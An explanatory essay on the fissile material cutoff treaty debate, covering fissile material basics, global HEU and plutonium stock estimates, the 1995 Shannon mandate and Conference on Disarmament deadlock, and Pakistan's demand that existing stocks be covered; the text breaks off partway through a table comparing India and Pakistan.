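# Whether a fissile material cutoff treaty should cover existing stocks

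## What is a fissile material cutoff treaty, and what are existing stocks?

A fissile material cutoff treaty is a proposed agreement under which states would stop producing highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium for nuclear weapons. Every nuclear weapon needs at least one of these two materials. The United Nations General Assembly called for such a treaty by consensus in December 1993, but more than thirty years later governments have still not held substantive negotiations on a text. Much of the disagreement is over whether the treaty should cover only future production or also the roughly 1,800 tonnes of HEU and separated plutonium that already exist, about four-fifths of which belongs to Russia and the United States. According to *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*, a guide by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, supporters of a production ban usually write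 FMCT, while states that want stocks included tend to drop "cut-off" and call for a fissile material treaty, or FMT.

### Why the material is the hard part

A nuclear explosion is a very fast chain reaction. When a neutron hits the nucleus of a fissile atom, the nucleus splits and releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Above a certain amount, called the critical mass, the reaction grows. Splitting about one kilogram of material, roughly the amount that split in each of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs, releases as much energy as 18,000 tonnes of chemical explosive.

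The knowledge of how to bring a critical mass together is old. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of HEU into another, and weapon builders have since made and stockpiled devices of this "gun" type without ever testing one. The standard chemistry for extracting plutonium has been in the open technical literature since the 1950s and 1960s. What a would-be weapon state cannot get from a library is the material, which does not occur in nature in usable form. The difficulty of producing it remains the main technical barrier to acquiring nuclear weapons, according to IPFM's *Global Fissile Material Report 2022* (2022). (The IPFM, or International Panel on Fissile Materials, is an independent group of arms-control experts from seventeen countries, and most public estimates of these stocks come from it.)

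One of the two routes to fissile material is uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical but differ in weight by about 1%, so a plant has to separate them by weight. Nearly all plants now do this with gas centrifuges. Operators turn the uranium into a gas and spin it very fast, which moves the heavier molecules slightly closer to the wall and lets the machine produce one stream a little richer in uranium-235 and another a little poorer. Repeating this many times raises the concentration. Most power reactors use fuel with up to 5% uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, classifies uranium as highly enriched and directly usable in weapons once it reaches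 20%, though actual weapons usually use more than 90%.

Twenty-five kilograms of 90% HEU contains 22.5 kg of uranium-235, as much as there is in about 3.2 tonnes of natural uranium. An enrichment plant needs more natural uranium than that because it leaves some of the uranium-235 in the waste stream.

Enrichment plants are awkward to regulate because the same technology serves civilian and military purposes, and the civilian side is far larger. The civilian plant that the European company Urenco runs at Eunice in the United States can do roughly a hundred times as much enrichment work a year as Pakistan's military plant at Kahuta, according to capacity figures in Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. A ban on production for weapons therefore cannot simply ban enrichment plants.

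Plutonium is made in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and decays, by way of neptunium, into plutonium-239. The spent fuel containing it is so radioactive that people can handle it only by remote control, which makes theft or diversion rather unrealistic. A reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium chemically, behind heavy shielding. Workers can handle the separated plutonium without shielding, though it is extremely dangerous to inhale. Stock estimates therefore include separated plutonium but not the plutonium still in spent fuel. The quantities can be small. North Korea's one production reactor, at Yongbyon, can make up to about 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year.

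Weapon designers prefer plutonium with more than 90% plutonium-239, but plutonium from spent power-reactor fuel, with only 50–60%, can also be used in a bomb. Many people in the nuclear industry once believed it could not, because its other isotopes emit stray neutrons that tend to start the chain reaction too early. IPFM explains that even in a Nagasaki-type design, the earliest possible false start would still produce an explosion equivalent to about 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and more modern designs are insensitive to the mix of isotopes. The large civilian stocks of plutonium are therefore weapon-usable, which matters a good deal for what "existing stocks" should include.

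### How much one warhead needs

The amount of fissile material in a weapon depends on its design, and the exact figures are mostly secret. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 60 kg of uranium enriched to around 80%. The Nagasaki bomb, which used explosives to compress its core, needed only 6 kg of plutonium. More modern single-stage weapons need perhaps 4–5 kg of plutonium or 12 kg of HEU. Most US and Russian warheads have two stages, with a fission explosion that ignites a fusion one, and generally contain both materials. IPFM estimates that they contain 3–4 kg of plutonium and, depending on the yield, 4–25 kg of HEU.

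An average is easier to use for sums over whole arsenals. The same IPFM report divides the weapon material that Russia and the United States held at the end of the Cold War by the number of warheads they deployed in the 1980s, which gives about 4 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of HEU per warhead. All later conversions from tonnes to warheads use these two figures. The HEU figure is probably too high for current warheads, which have lower yields than many Cold War ones and may contain 10–20 kg, so dividing by 25 kg will tend to understate how many weapons a stock of HEU could supply.

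These averages are easy to confuse with the IAEA's "significant quantities", which are 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU (nearly 28 kg of 90% HEU). The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* describes a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which inspectors cannot rule out that a bomb could be made, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA uses it as a threshold for planning inspections.

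### What the treaty would ban and what it would allow

Experts from 25 states spent eight weeks in 2014 and 2015 discussing the treaty. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts to make recommendations on possible aspects* (2015) records their consensus on its core, which should be a legally binding, non-discriminatory, multilateral and verifiable ban on producing fissile material "for nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices".

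The last phrase ties the ban to a purpose, so production for other purposes would continue. In *Taking Stock of the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty Process*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, Podvig (2024) points out that any such treaty will need rules to keep new material made for civilian or permitted military uses out of weapons. Civilian material includes the plutonium that France and Russia separate from power-reactor fuel. The military material is mainly fuel for submarines and other naval vessels. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and India run their naval reactors on HEU, while China and France are thought to use low-enriched uranium. India is believed to be producing HEU for this purpose now, and Russia still makes it for naval and other reactors. In September 2025 the US Department of Energy awarded a contract for a pilot plant meant partly to supply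 HEU for naval reactors.

A cutoff would mainly affect the nine nuclear-armed states. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons have already promised not to make material for them, and they accept IAEA inspection. The NPT recognises five of the nine as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All five have stopped producing material for weapons, some decades ago, and a cutoff would turn a halt they can reverse into a legal obligation. Only the other four, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, might have to shut down production.

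The Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member body in Geneva, is responsible for negotiating the treaty. Its members include all nine nuclear-armed states. Under its rules of procedure (Conference on Disarmament, 2022), members make every decision by consensus, including the annual decision on a programme of work, so a single objection can keep talks from starting. The Shannon mandate, which the Conference accepted in 1995 as the basis for negotiations, leaves open whether the treaty should cover existing stocks.

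### What already exists

Existing stocks are the fissile material that states have produced before the treaty enters into force. Each year without a treaty adds to the material that a production ban would not cover. Radioactive decay will not meaningfully reduce these stocks on any timescale that matters to policy, because plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years and uranium-235 has a far longer one.

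At the start of 2025 the world held about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU), of which about 1,100 tonnes was in weapons or available for them. It also held about 565 tonnes of separated plutonium, of which about 140 tonnes was in weapons or available for them and 425 tonnes was not, according to IPFM's *Fissile material stocks*. IPFM's longer account, *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks*, gives 570 tonnes of plutonium because it also counts the small civilian holdings of non-nuclear-weapon states other than Japan.

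The figures in the table below come from the appendix that IPFM members wrote for Kristensen and Korda. All amounts are in tonnes, and "for weapons" means in warheads or available for them.

| State | HEU, total | HEU for weapons | Plutonium, total | Plutonium for weapons | Production for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 680 | 672 | 193 | 88 | Stopped (HEU 1988, plutonium 2010) |
| United States | 476 | 361 | 87.8 | 38.4 | Stopped (HEU 1992, plutonium 1988) |
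| France | 29 | 25 | 105 | 6 | Stopped (HEU 1996, plutonium 1992) |
| United Kingdom | 23 | 22 | 120 | 3.2 | Stopped (HEU 1962, plutonium 1995) |
| China | 14 | 14 | 3 | 2.9 | Stopped (HEU 1987, plutonium 1991) |
| India | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0.73 | Plutonium continues; HEU is for naval fuel |
| Pakistan | 6 | 5.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | Both continue |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.87 | Plutonium continues; HEU unknown |
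| North Korea | Uncertain | Uncertain | 0.04 | 0.04 | Plutonium continues; HEU uncertain |
| States without nuclear weapons | Over 4 | 0 | 44.4 (Japan) | 0 | None |
| **World** | **1,240** | **1,100** | **565** | **140** | |

Some of these figures are much less certain than they appear. The US and British weapon figures are based on official declarations, but Russia has never published its total, and the estimate of its weapon HEU could be off by 120 tonnes in either direction. That margin is larger than the combined HEU holdings of all states other than Russia and the United States. The French figure of 25 tonnes may be far too high, because a 2014 analysis of the old Pierrelatte enrichment plant suggests 6 to 10 tonnes. For North Korea, estimates of possible HEU production range from 330 to 1,860 kg.

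Even so, the stocks are large compared with the arsenals, which held about 12,200 warheads in January 2026. At 4 kg per warhead, 140 tonnes of plutonium would supply 35,000 warheads, or 17,500 at the IAEA's more cautious figure of 8 kg. At 25 kg per warhead, 1,100 tonnes of HEU would supply 44,000. The plutonium and HEU totals can't be added together, because a typical two-stage warhead uses both materials.

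Some countries have far more surplus material than others. Russia's 88 tonnes of weapon plutonium would be enough for about 22,000 warheads, compared with roughly 4,400 in its military stockpile. China's 2.9 tonnes would be enough for about 725, and SIPRI estimates its arsenal at 620 warheads and growing. India's plutonium would be enough for about 180, slightly fewer than the 190 warheads it is thought to have, a gap that mostly reflects how rough such estimates are. A ban on new production could therefore limit China or India fairly soon, while Russia could keep building warheads from existing stocks for a very long time.

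Current production is small relative to existing stocks. Based on IPFM's estimates for the end of 2020 and the start of 2025, the four states still making plutonium for weapons added a total of about 220 kg in four years, or about 55 kg a year. That is enough for about 14 warheads a year and equals about 0.04% of the existing weapon stock. These figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude, because the uncertainty in Pakistan's estimate alone is nearly as large as the whole increase, and they exclude Pakistan's HEU. Still, they suggest that a cutoff-only treaty would do little about the amount of weapon material that exists today and would matter mostly for what it prevents later, such as a large build-up by a state that has stopped producing.

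### The categories that matter in the dispute

"Existing stocks" covers material in quite different situations, and a state may willingly let inspectors see some of it but firmly refuse access to the rest.

- **Material in warheads.** About 9,750 warheads are in military stockpiles for potential use. On the averages above they contain around 40 tonnes of plutonium and 240 tonnes of HEU. This is the most secret part of the stock, since the amount in a given warhead reveals something about its design.
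- **Material in reserve for weapons.** This is what remains available for weapons outside assembled warheads. Subtracting all warheads, retired ones included, from the weapon totals leaves something like 90 tonnes of plutonium and 800 tonnes of HEU. The calculation is crude, but it would have to be wrong by a wide margin before the reserve stopped being the largest part of the weapon stock.
- **Material from retired warheads.** Russia and the United States each have more than 1,000 retired warheads waiting for dismantlement. Taking a warhead apart does not remove its material from the weapon stock. The United Kingdom returns it to the military stockpile, as IPFM's *Global Fissile Material Report 2015* (2015) notes, and France has since stated outright that it will use material from the weapons it gave up in the 1990s to make new ones as necessary.
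- **Declared excess material.** Here a state has announced that it no longer needs some of its weapon material for weapons. The United States has about 49 tonnes of such plutonium, most of it still in the form of weapon components. Russia has 25 tonnes that it pledged not to use for military purposes, though a law of October 2025 may have cancelled that pledge.
- **Naval material.** The United States keeps 84.7 tonnes of HEU in reserve as fuel for naval reactors, which would be enough for nearly 3,400 warheads. It accounts for most of the world's HEU outside the weapon category.
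- **Civilian material.** Nearly all of this is plutonium from power-reactor fuel: 117 tonnes in the United Kingdom, 99 in France, 66 in Russia and 44 belonging to Japan. India's 11 tonnes or so of unsafeguarded power-reactor plutonium, which it intends as fuel for breeder reactors, also sits here in the SIPRI table, although no international inspector watches over it.

Whether material counts as "for weapons" thus depends largely on its origin and on what states have promised. Kristensen and Korda's appendix counts material as not directly available for weapons if a state made it outside its weapon programme or has pledged not to use it in weapons, though much of it could physically be used in them. International inspectors or a treaty partner monitor only about 160 of the 565 tonnes of plutonium and about 10 of the 1,240 tonnes of HEU.

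### What it could mean to cover stocks

When a government says that the treaty should cover existing stocks, it may be asking for any of four things.

The mildest option is declaration, in which each state would report how much fissile material it holds on a given date. Podvig notes that a treaty could require only this. The United States and the United Kingdom have published totals for their HEU, and doing so took no material out of their weapon programmes.

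Inspection goes further, because outsiders would check and monitor the material. Inspection need not involve warheads. European inspectors already safeguard France's civilian plutonium, while the slightly larger British stock has been under no international safeguards since the United Kingdom left the European Union's system.

A treaty could also bar certain material from use in weapons. Some of the United Nations experts argued for a rule that the amount of material assigned to weapons could not increase, whether through new production, transfers from abroad or the diversion of civilian stocks. This rule would leave present arsenals and reserves intact. Other experts replied that it makes sense only with a baseline declaration to measure against, and some thought the idea too unclear to put into a treaty.

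Reduction is the most demanding option because states would have to get rid of some or all of their stock, for example by diluting HEU into fuel for power reactors. Several of the experts wanted the treaty to aim for reduction. Others replied that this was outside the mandate and would lose the treaty the support it needs.

Some of these demands support one another (a bar on weapon use can't be verified without inspections), but a state can accept one without the others, and can accept it for its civilian plutonium while refusing it for its weapon reserve. Deciding whether a cutoff treaty should cover existing stocks therefore means deciding which material each state should have to declare, open to inspection, keep out of weapons or eliminate.

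## Why does the negotiating mandate leave existing stocks undecided?

The Conference on Disarmament accepted the Shannon mandate in March 1995. Governments left the question of existing stocks open because no wording that settled it either way could have won consensus, and they wanted a mandate before a major NPT conference that April. The dispute was already several decades old. At first, the United States wanted a production cutoff, and the Soviet Union, which had much less material, refused one.

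### The American offers of the 1950s and 1960s

The cutoff began as a substitute for eliminating stocks. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous atomic activities and states would dispose of their existing bombs. It withdrew the plan in 1955. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), in a once-confidential history of its work under President Johnson, explains that the U.S. government no longer believed anyone could verify the complete elimination of nuclear weapon stocks. A halt to production would at least roughly cap them, and each side could then move some material to peaceful uses.

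In *We can't go on the way we are*, a collection of declassified US documents, Burr (2010) treats a White House meeting on 11 September 1956 as the key moment. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a cutoff would force the military to revise all its war plans. President Eisenhower was more worried about nuclear weapons spreading to many countries, and he believed that a cutoff would still leave the United States with a very substantial arsenal. In December 1956, before the United States had presented the idea to the United Nations, officials were already raising the problem of existing stocks, asking whether a cutoff would oblige states to disclose their past production.

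In February 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter argued for a cutoff partly because it would preserve an American advantage in fissile material of about ten to one. The Joint Chiefs estimated in 1961 that a freeze in mid-1963 would leave the ratio at three to one. But Herter's colleague at the Defense Department opposed the cutoff in 1960 because he wanted more material for air-defence and anti-missile weapons. Britain, which was well behind the United States, said in 1958 that it could accept a cutoff if it was properly verified and if the Americans supplied the material Britain needed to complete its weapons programme. The two countries' agreement that July led to the exchange of fissile material as well as weapon designs.

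The Soviet Union had no such supplier. In February 1964 its chief negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, asked his American counterpart why Moscow should accept a cutoff when the United States had been producing fissile materials for five years longer. Soviet officials also argued that a cutoff required too much inspection, did nothing to reduce the nuclear threat, and might reveal the size of their stockpile. This last worry makes sense if inspectors can estimate a plant's past production from its capacity.

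To address the head start, the United States offered to transfer material out of existing stocks. In August 1960 it offered to set aside 30 tonnes of uranium-235 for peaceful uses if the Soviet Union did the same. At 25 kg of 90% HEU per warhead, that is enough for about 1,300 warheads on each side. By March 1962 US officials were willing to consider up to 50 tonnes. They estimated that if both countries gave up equal amounts, the Soviet stock would run out first.

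In September 1965 the US ambassador to the United Nations, Arthur Goldberg, offered to transfer 60 tonnes of American weapon-grade uranium if the Soviet Union transferred 40 tonnes of uranium, with both countries destroying nuclear weapons to obtain it (Aftergood, *Once Upon a Time the US Led the World*). The United States repeated the offer in Geneva in 1966 and also asked for a halt to the production of weapon-usable material (Hafemeister, *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency*). Together, the two transfers would have used up about 4,000 warheads' worth of highly enriched uranium.

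This offer was large, but less generous than it looks. The United States would have given up 60 tonnes and the Soviet Union 40, narrowing the absolute gap between their stocks by 20 tonnes. The ratio would have narrowed only if the US stock was less than one and a half times the Soviet one. At three to one, the United States would have had to give up 120 tonnes for every 40 Soviet tonnes to keep the ratio unchanged. The real ratio in 1965 was probably below three to one and falling, so it is hard to say whether the offer would have narrowed it. The Soviet Union rejected the offer, arguing that it would not reduce the threat of nuclear war and would eliminate only obsolescent weapons.

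Both sides' stated reasons may not be the full explanation. Burr thinks both governments used these proposals partly as propaganda and never let diplomacy override their military plans. Washington found the Soviet counterproposal, to destroy all nuclear weapons, as unacceptable as Moscow found the cutoff. They came closest to a joint step in April 1964, when they and Britain announced parallel reductions in production. Nobody inspected these reductions, and the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency doubted that Moscow had kept its promise to stop building two large plutonium reactors.

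American enthusiasm for a cutoff followed the size of the US lead over the Soviet Union in stocks. The Joint Chiefs warned in 1964 that this lead would shrink after 1965 and that a cutoff might stop being an advantage. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that interest declined because the Soviet Union was catching up so quickly. At a National Security Council meeting in March 1969, President Nixon said of the old proposals to "let it rest there", and they soon disappeared from the American agenda. In 1982, during the Reagan administration's build-up, the Soviet Union proposed a cutoff.

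### A resolution that dropped stockpiling

By the early 1990s the two countries had far more material than they could need. President George H. W. Bush announced in July 1992 that the United States would produce no more for weapons, and President Clinton took up the idea of a treaty in a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 1993. *The Fissban* (du Preez, 2005) quotes a passage in which Clinton warned that growing stockpiles of plutonium and HEU were increasing the danger of nuclear terrorism, and then called for an agreement to ban their production. This is slightly odd, because such a ban would not affect the material he had just described as dangerous.

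The General Assembly followed in December with resolution 48/75L, which recommended negotiating a "non-discriminatory multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable treaty" to ban production for nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices. Earlier resolutions had referred to "production and stockpiling". Du Preez writes that the 1993 text left out stockpiles to gain consensus. This omission therefore allowed every government to support the resolution, and the mandate that followed adopted its wording.

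The word "non-discriminatory", which the mandate took over, can support either side. UNIDIR's *Negotiation of a Ban on the Production of Fissile Material* (2013), a guide by the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that the word was meant to secure the same rules for states with and without nuclear weapons, in contrast to the NPT. A production ban is non-discriminatory in its rule, since every party would have to stop production, but much less so in its result, because some parties would keep enough material for thousands of warheads and most would have none.

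### What CD/1299 contains

In January 1994 the Conference on Disarmament asked Gerald Shannon, Canada's ambassador, to find out what kind of negotiation its members could accept. By the middle of the year they had agreed that the Conference should host the negotiation. By September they had agreed in principle to set up a negotiating committee, but they had not agreed on its mandate, and Shannon continued his consultations into 1995.

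According to UNIDIR, the main disagreement was over stocks. The five nuclear-weapon states and India wanted the treaty to cover only future production. Pakistan and many other delegations wanted states to declare their existing stockpiles too, and thought the treaty would be a meaningful disarmament measure only if it covered them. Egypt and several of its neighbours went further and asked for international inspection of all weapon-usable stocks, mainly because of Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. Du Preez also names Iran and Algeria among the states that insisted on including stocks.

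Shannon (1995), in *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations*, presented the result on 24 March 1995. The document, numbered CD/1299, is less than two pages long. The mandate itself consists of three numbered points:

1. The Conference sets up an ad hoc (temporary) committee, whose title speaks of a "ban on the production of fissile material" for nuclear explosives.
2. The committee is to negotiate a treaty banning that production, with the same string of adjectives as in resolution 48/75L.
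3. The committee is to report on its progress before the end of the 1995 session.

Shannon's covering report leaves the treaty's scope open, although these points, read alone, seem to limit it to production. He wrote that some delegations believed the mandate would let the committee consider only future production, while others believed it would also allow past production. A third group also wanted to consider other issues, such as how states manage their material. He then recorded the delegations' agreement that the mandate "does not preclude any delegation from raising for consideration" any of these issues in the committee.

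The document is carefully worded and does not contain the words "stocks" or "stockpiles". Shannon wrote instead of "past production", which keeps the subject within the vocabulary of a production ban. Delegations obtained a right to *raise* the issue for consideration, but other delegations did not promise to negotiate about it or to include it in the treaty. The agreement on this right also sits outside the three numbered points. A government that dislikes it can therefore say that the committee's instructions mention only production, while one that likes it can reply that every delegation agreed to it, and that there would have been no reason to write it down if the numbered points had already settled the matter.

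Neither reading is clearly wrong on the text alone. The production-only reading fits the instruction to the committee better, but it can't justify ruling a proposal on stocks out of order, because the delegations agreed not to do that. The most natural interpretation is probably that the committee must negotiate a production ban and members may propose adding stocks to it, but that nobody has agreed in advance to accept such a proposal.

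Shannon also sorted the views by when the material was made. He did not distinguish between civilian plutonium, declared excess material and warheads, or between declaring a stock and reducing it. States might have found it easier to compromise on those distinctions than on whether to cover past production as well as future production. A mandate to discuss them one by one might have been useful, but there is no sign that anyone tried to write one.

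### Why both sides could accept it

The nuclear-weapon states and India risked little by accepting a debate on stocks. The committee's title and instructions mentioned only production, and under the consensus rule any of them could block a treaty text that covered stocks.

Pakistan, Egypt and the others that wanted stocks covered were protected too. They had a written record that the issue was legitimate, and they could withhold consensus later if the negotiations ignored it. Ten years later, Egypt's representative still treated Shannon's report as such a record, telling the Conference that it reflected Egypt's position on stocks.

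Timing also helped keep the question of stocks open. In April and May 1995 the parties to the NPT had to decide how long to extend the treaty. The United States was campaigning for an indefinite extension and wanted to show that the nuclear-weapon states were making progress on disarmament. Du Preez says that delegations saw the permission to raise wider issues as necessary for getting a mandate in time, and that the mandate then played an important part in the campaign. According to a chronology by the US government's International Information Programs, the Conference adopted Shannon's report on 24 March, Britain announced on 18 April that it had stopped producing material for explosives, and on 11 May the NPT parties called for the "immediate commencement and early conclusion" of negotiations under the new mandate.

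The United States and its allies thus gained something from the mandate within seven weeks, before treaty negotiations had begun. States that wanted a treaty to cover stocks would gain only if negotiations began and produced one that did. Once the NPT was extended, they could no longer use the extension as leverage, which probably weakened their position, though nothing indicates that they would have got better terms by holding out.

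Governments continued to read the mandate in two ways. UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Discusses Question of a Fissile Material Cut-Off Treaty*, a summary of a debate in June 2005, contains statements by twenty governments. Pakistan supported the Shannon mandate and said that the treaty must deal with past production and that members should drop the word "cut-off" from the treaty's name. China agreed to negotiate on the basis of the same document but said the treaty should not include existing stockpiles. Russia also ruled out covering stocks, while South Africa wanted them included. Germany said that whether or not the treaty included stocks from the beginning, it should effectively prevent military stocks from growing.

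### From the 1998 committee to the 2009 programme of work

The Conference did not act on its mandate for three years. Many non-aligned states, most of them without nuclear weapons, wanted to tie the negotiations to a timetable for nuclear disarmament, but the five nuclear-weapon states refused.

The nuclear tests by India and Pakistan in 1998 briefly changed the situation. On 11 August the Conference agreed, in decision CD/1547, to set up the committee that Shannon had proposed. India, Pakistan and Israel could each have blocked this, but the terms were those of the Shannon mandate, so none of them had to give up anything on stocks. Agreeing to talks also did not commit them to accepting a treaty. India could join expecting a treaty on future production, which it had wanted all along. Pakistan could join and raise past production. It later reminded the Conference that it had agreed to begin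 in 1998 and said that its position had not changed. Israel could allow the talks to start without declaring any material.

The committee met under another Canadian ambassador, Mark Moher, for the last three weeks of the 1998 session. It has not met since. A committee lasts only as long as the Conference's yearly programme of work, and in 1999 the members could not agree on a new programme. Three weeks was far too short to find out whether the mandate's ambiguity would let the committee discuss stocks seriously without the talks breaking down.

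The Conference stalled in 1999 mostly because of disagreements over its other business. In 1998 it had run separate committees on fissile material and on security assurances, which are promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that don't have them. In 1999 members began to treat fissile material, security assurances, nuclear disarmament and the prevention of an arms race in outer space as a package. China, worried by American plans for missile defence, would not let work on fissile material go ahead without work on outer space. Russia soon took China's side, and the United States firmly opposed negotiating a treaty on space weapons. Because the whole package needed consensus, any member that objected to one mandate could block work on all four.

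Successive presidents of the Conference tried to fix this with more flexible wording. In 2000 Ambassador Amorim of Brazil proposed four committees, two to negotiate and two to exchange views or examine proposals. He added a declaration that the Conference was a negotiating body, whatever the wording of the individual mandates. In 2003 five ambassadors made a proposal that referred to results that might lead "in time, to international instruments acceptable to all". China could accept the proposal's language on outer space, but by then the US government was reviewing its whole policy on a fissile material treaty.

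The US review, released in July 2004, undid a part of the Shannon mandate that had seemed secure, the requirement that the treaty be verifiable. The United States still supported a legally binding ban on production, but had concluded that it was "not realistically possible to verify the treaty in any meaningful way". It said that effective inspections would be so extensive that they could harm core security interests, and so expensive that many countries would hesitate to accept them. (UNIDIR dates this conclusion to 2006, but du Preez was already quoting it in the spring of 2005, and South Africa complained about it in a debate that June.) At the General Assembly later in 2004, only the United States and Palau voted against Canada's resolution supporting the treaty, while Britain and Israel abstained and Pakistan voted in favour.

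In May 2006 the United States presented its own draft treaty and a new draft mandate, neither of which provided for verification. According to Burr, the treaty would have needed only the five nuclear-weapon states to bring it into force. The draft treaty followed the usual American position on existing stocks. In Geneva, the American proposals created a second basic disagreement among members about the mandate. By 2008, according to UNIDIR, Pakistan would not accept a text that omitted verification and the United States would not accept one that mentioned it. That year the presidents tried to handle verification as Shannon had handled stocks, with a text that called for "negotiations" and let every delegation submit proposals on any issue it considered relevant. They never put the text to a decision because they could see it would fail.

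The change of government in Washington in 2009 removed this obstacle, as President Obama's administration accepted verification again. China and Russia stopped insisting on negotiations about outer space, and a number of non-aligned states dropped the same demand for security assurances. On 29 May the president of the Conference, the Algerian ambassador Idriss Jazairy, presented a programme of work, which the Conference adopted without objection as decision CD/1864. It set up four working groups, of which only the one on fissile material had a mandate to negotiate. All four were to consider "all relevant views and proposals, past, present and future". After ten years of dispute, the members had returned to Shannon's 1995 mandate, which left open whether the treaty would cover existing stocks. Members then blocked the appointment of chairs and the timetable, and the working group never met.

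### Did leaving the question open do any harm?

Leaving existing stocks undecided arguably did little harm. Between 1995 and May 2009, negotiations were stopped by the demand for a disarmament timetable, the argument over outer space and the American reversal on verification, all of which could be resolved without settling the treaty's scope. Without the ambiguity there would probably have been no mandate in 1995 and no committee in 1998, given how firmly the two sides had stated their positions to Shannon. The Conference's deadlock also extends well beyond fissile material. In its 2022 decision on its work, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Conference acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" over starting negotiations on any agenda item.

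However, leaving stocks undecided became a bigger problem the longer the talks took to begin. In the 2005 debate, New Zealand's ambassador, Tim Caughley, called the mandate clever and painstaking work, but said that some states' stocks had undoubtedly grown in the ten years since. He questioned whether the world could still accept a mandate that might exclude them. Such growth hardly changes the world total, but it can matter a lot between India and Pakistan, whose stocks of weapon plutonium are small and similar in size. With each year of delay, the states still producing fissile material had more of it to protect or worry about, so each side had more to gain from winning the decision on stocks.

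The ambiguity also removed any pressure to compromise, because each side could truthfully keep saying that it supported the mandate without offering the other anything. Du Preez thought in 2005 that positions on scope were probably further apart than in 1998. This is one observer's impression, but it fits the statements governments made in Geneva that year.

A more serious problem is that a right to raise an issue is of little use to a state that expects to lose the argument. Such a state could join the talks and refuse consensus at the end, but it would then be blamed for wrecking a nearly finished treaty. It could more easily refuse to start talks until the others made a commitment on stocks, and it could keep refusing indefinitely. Shannon's formula depended on no state refusing to start. Pakistan did so soon after the Conference adopted the programme of work in May 2009, asking to know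 before any talks whether the treaty would deal with stocks.

Shannon's compromise made sense for a negotiation that was supposed to report back within the year. It did not cause the deadlock of the following decade, and the members would almost certainly not have agreed to a clearer mandate in 1995. By 2009, however, it was serving them poorly, because they had used it to agree to start talks without finding out whether they could agree on what the talks would cover.

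## Why do Pakistan and many states without nuclear weapons want stocks covered?

Pakistan wants the treaty to cover existing stocks because it believes that India has more fissile material and that a ban on new production would make this lead permanent. States without nuclear weapons that also want stocks covered usually argue instead that a ban on production alone would require almost nothing of the countries with the largest arsenals. Pakistan makes that argument too, so the two positions can sound alike in Geneva even though Pakistan's concern is India's stocks.

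### What Pakistan objects to

In February 2010 Zamir Akram, Pakistan's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, explained why his government would not agree to start negotiations on a cutoff. According to Fihn and Acheson's *Enhancing collective security through action*, written for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, he argued that the states that had already halted production would give up nothing. Of the three other nuclear-armed states he considered, Israel had a special status and India had recently received a waiver from international rules on nuclear trade, so in his view the treaty would disadvantage only Pakistan.

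The waiver came from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of countries that export nuclear material and technology under conditions they set jointly. For about thirty years its members had restricted nuclear trade with India and Pakistan, neither of which belongs to the NPT or lets inspectors see its whole nuclear programme. In 2008 the group lifted the restrictions for India but kept them for Pakistan. India has since signed civil nuclear agreements with several countries.

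Pakistan's complaint is partly about uranium. India has limited uranium of its own, which its power reactors and weapon programme both need. In *Pakistan's Nuclear Buildup Vexes FMCT Talks*, Crail explains that critics of the waiver argue India can now buy foreign uranium for the power reactors and keep its own for weapons. Pakistan also worries about plutonium from power reactors. India opened many of its civilian reactors to IAEA inspectors, but Pakistani officials told the newspaper Dawn in 2017 that eight reactors, India's breeder programme and about 5 tonnes of separated plutonium remained outside safeguards. According to Kristensen and Korda, India also decided, as part of its 2005 nuclear initiative with the United States, to keep all its reprocessing plants closed to the inspectors.

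Akram's statements became firmer over time. In January 2011, after the United States had called for India's eventual admission to the suppliers' group, he said that Pakistan would "be forced to take measures" to keep its deterrent credible. On 4 June 2014, as IPFM reported, he told the Conference that a cutoff would "freeze the discriminatory status quo and confront Pakistan's security with a permanent disadvantage". The next day he said that Pakistan would not agree to begin talks unless the mandate explicitly included existing stocks. The Shannon mandate did not meet this condition, because it only allows states to raise the subject during the talks.

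Pakistan has kept to this position. In late 2025, it explained a vote at the UN General Assembly by calling a treaty that only stops future production a "non-starter" and saying that the Shannon mandate was no longer useful. It voted against a paragraph mentioning the 2009 programme of work, although it had accepted the same wording, with reservations, in earlier years. The Russian state outlet Sputnik Arabic (2026) reported that in October 2026 Pakistan again complained that discriminatory waivers and selective safeguards were undermining the non-proliferation regime, especially in South Asia.

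### Does India have a lead?

The 2014 figures below come from IPFM's report on Akram's speeches. The later figures come from Kristensen and Korda, and give amounts of material at the start of 2025 and warhead numbers in January 2026.

| | India, 2014 | Pakistan, 2014 | India, latest | Pakistan, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium for weapons (tonnes) | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.73 ± 0.17 | 0.62 ± 0.21 |
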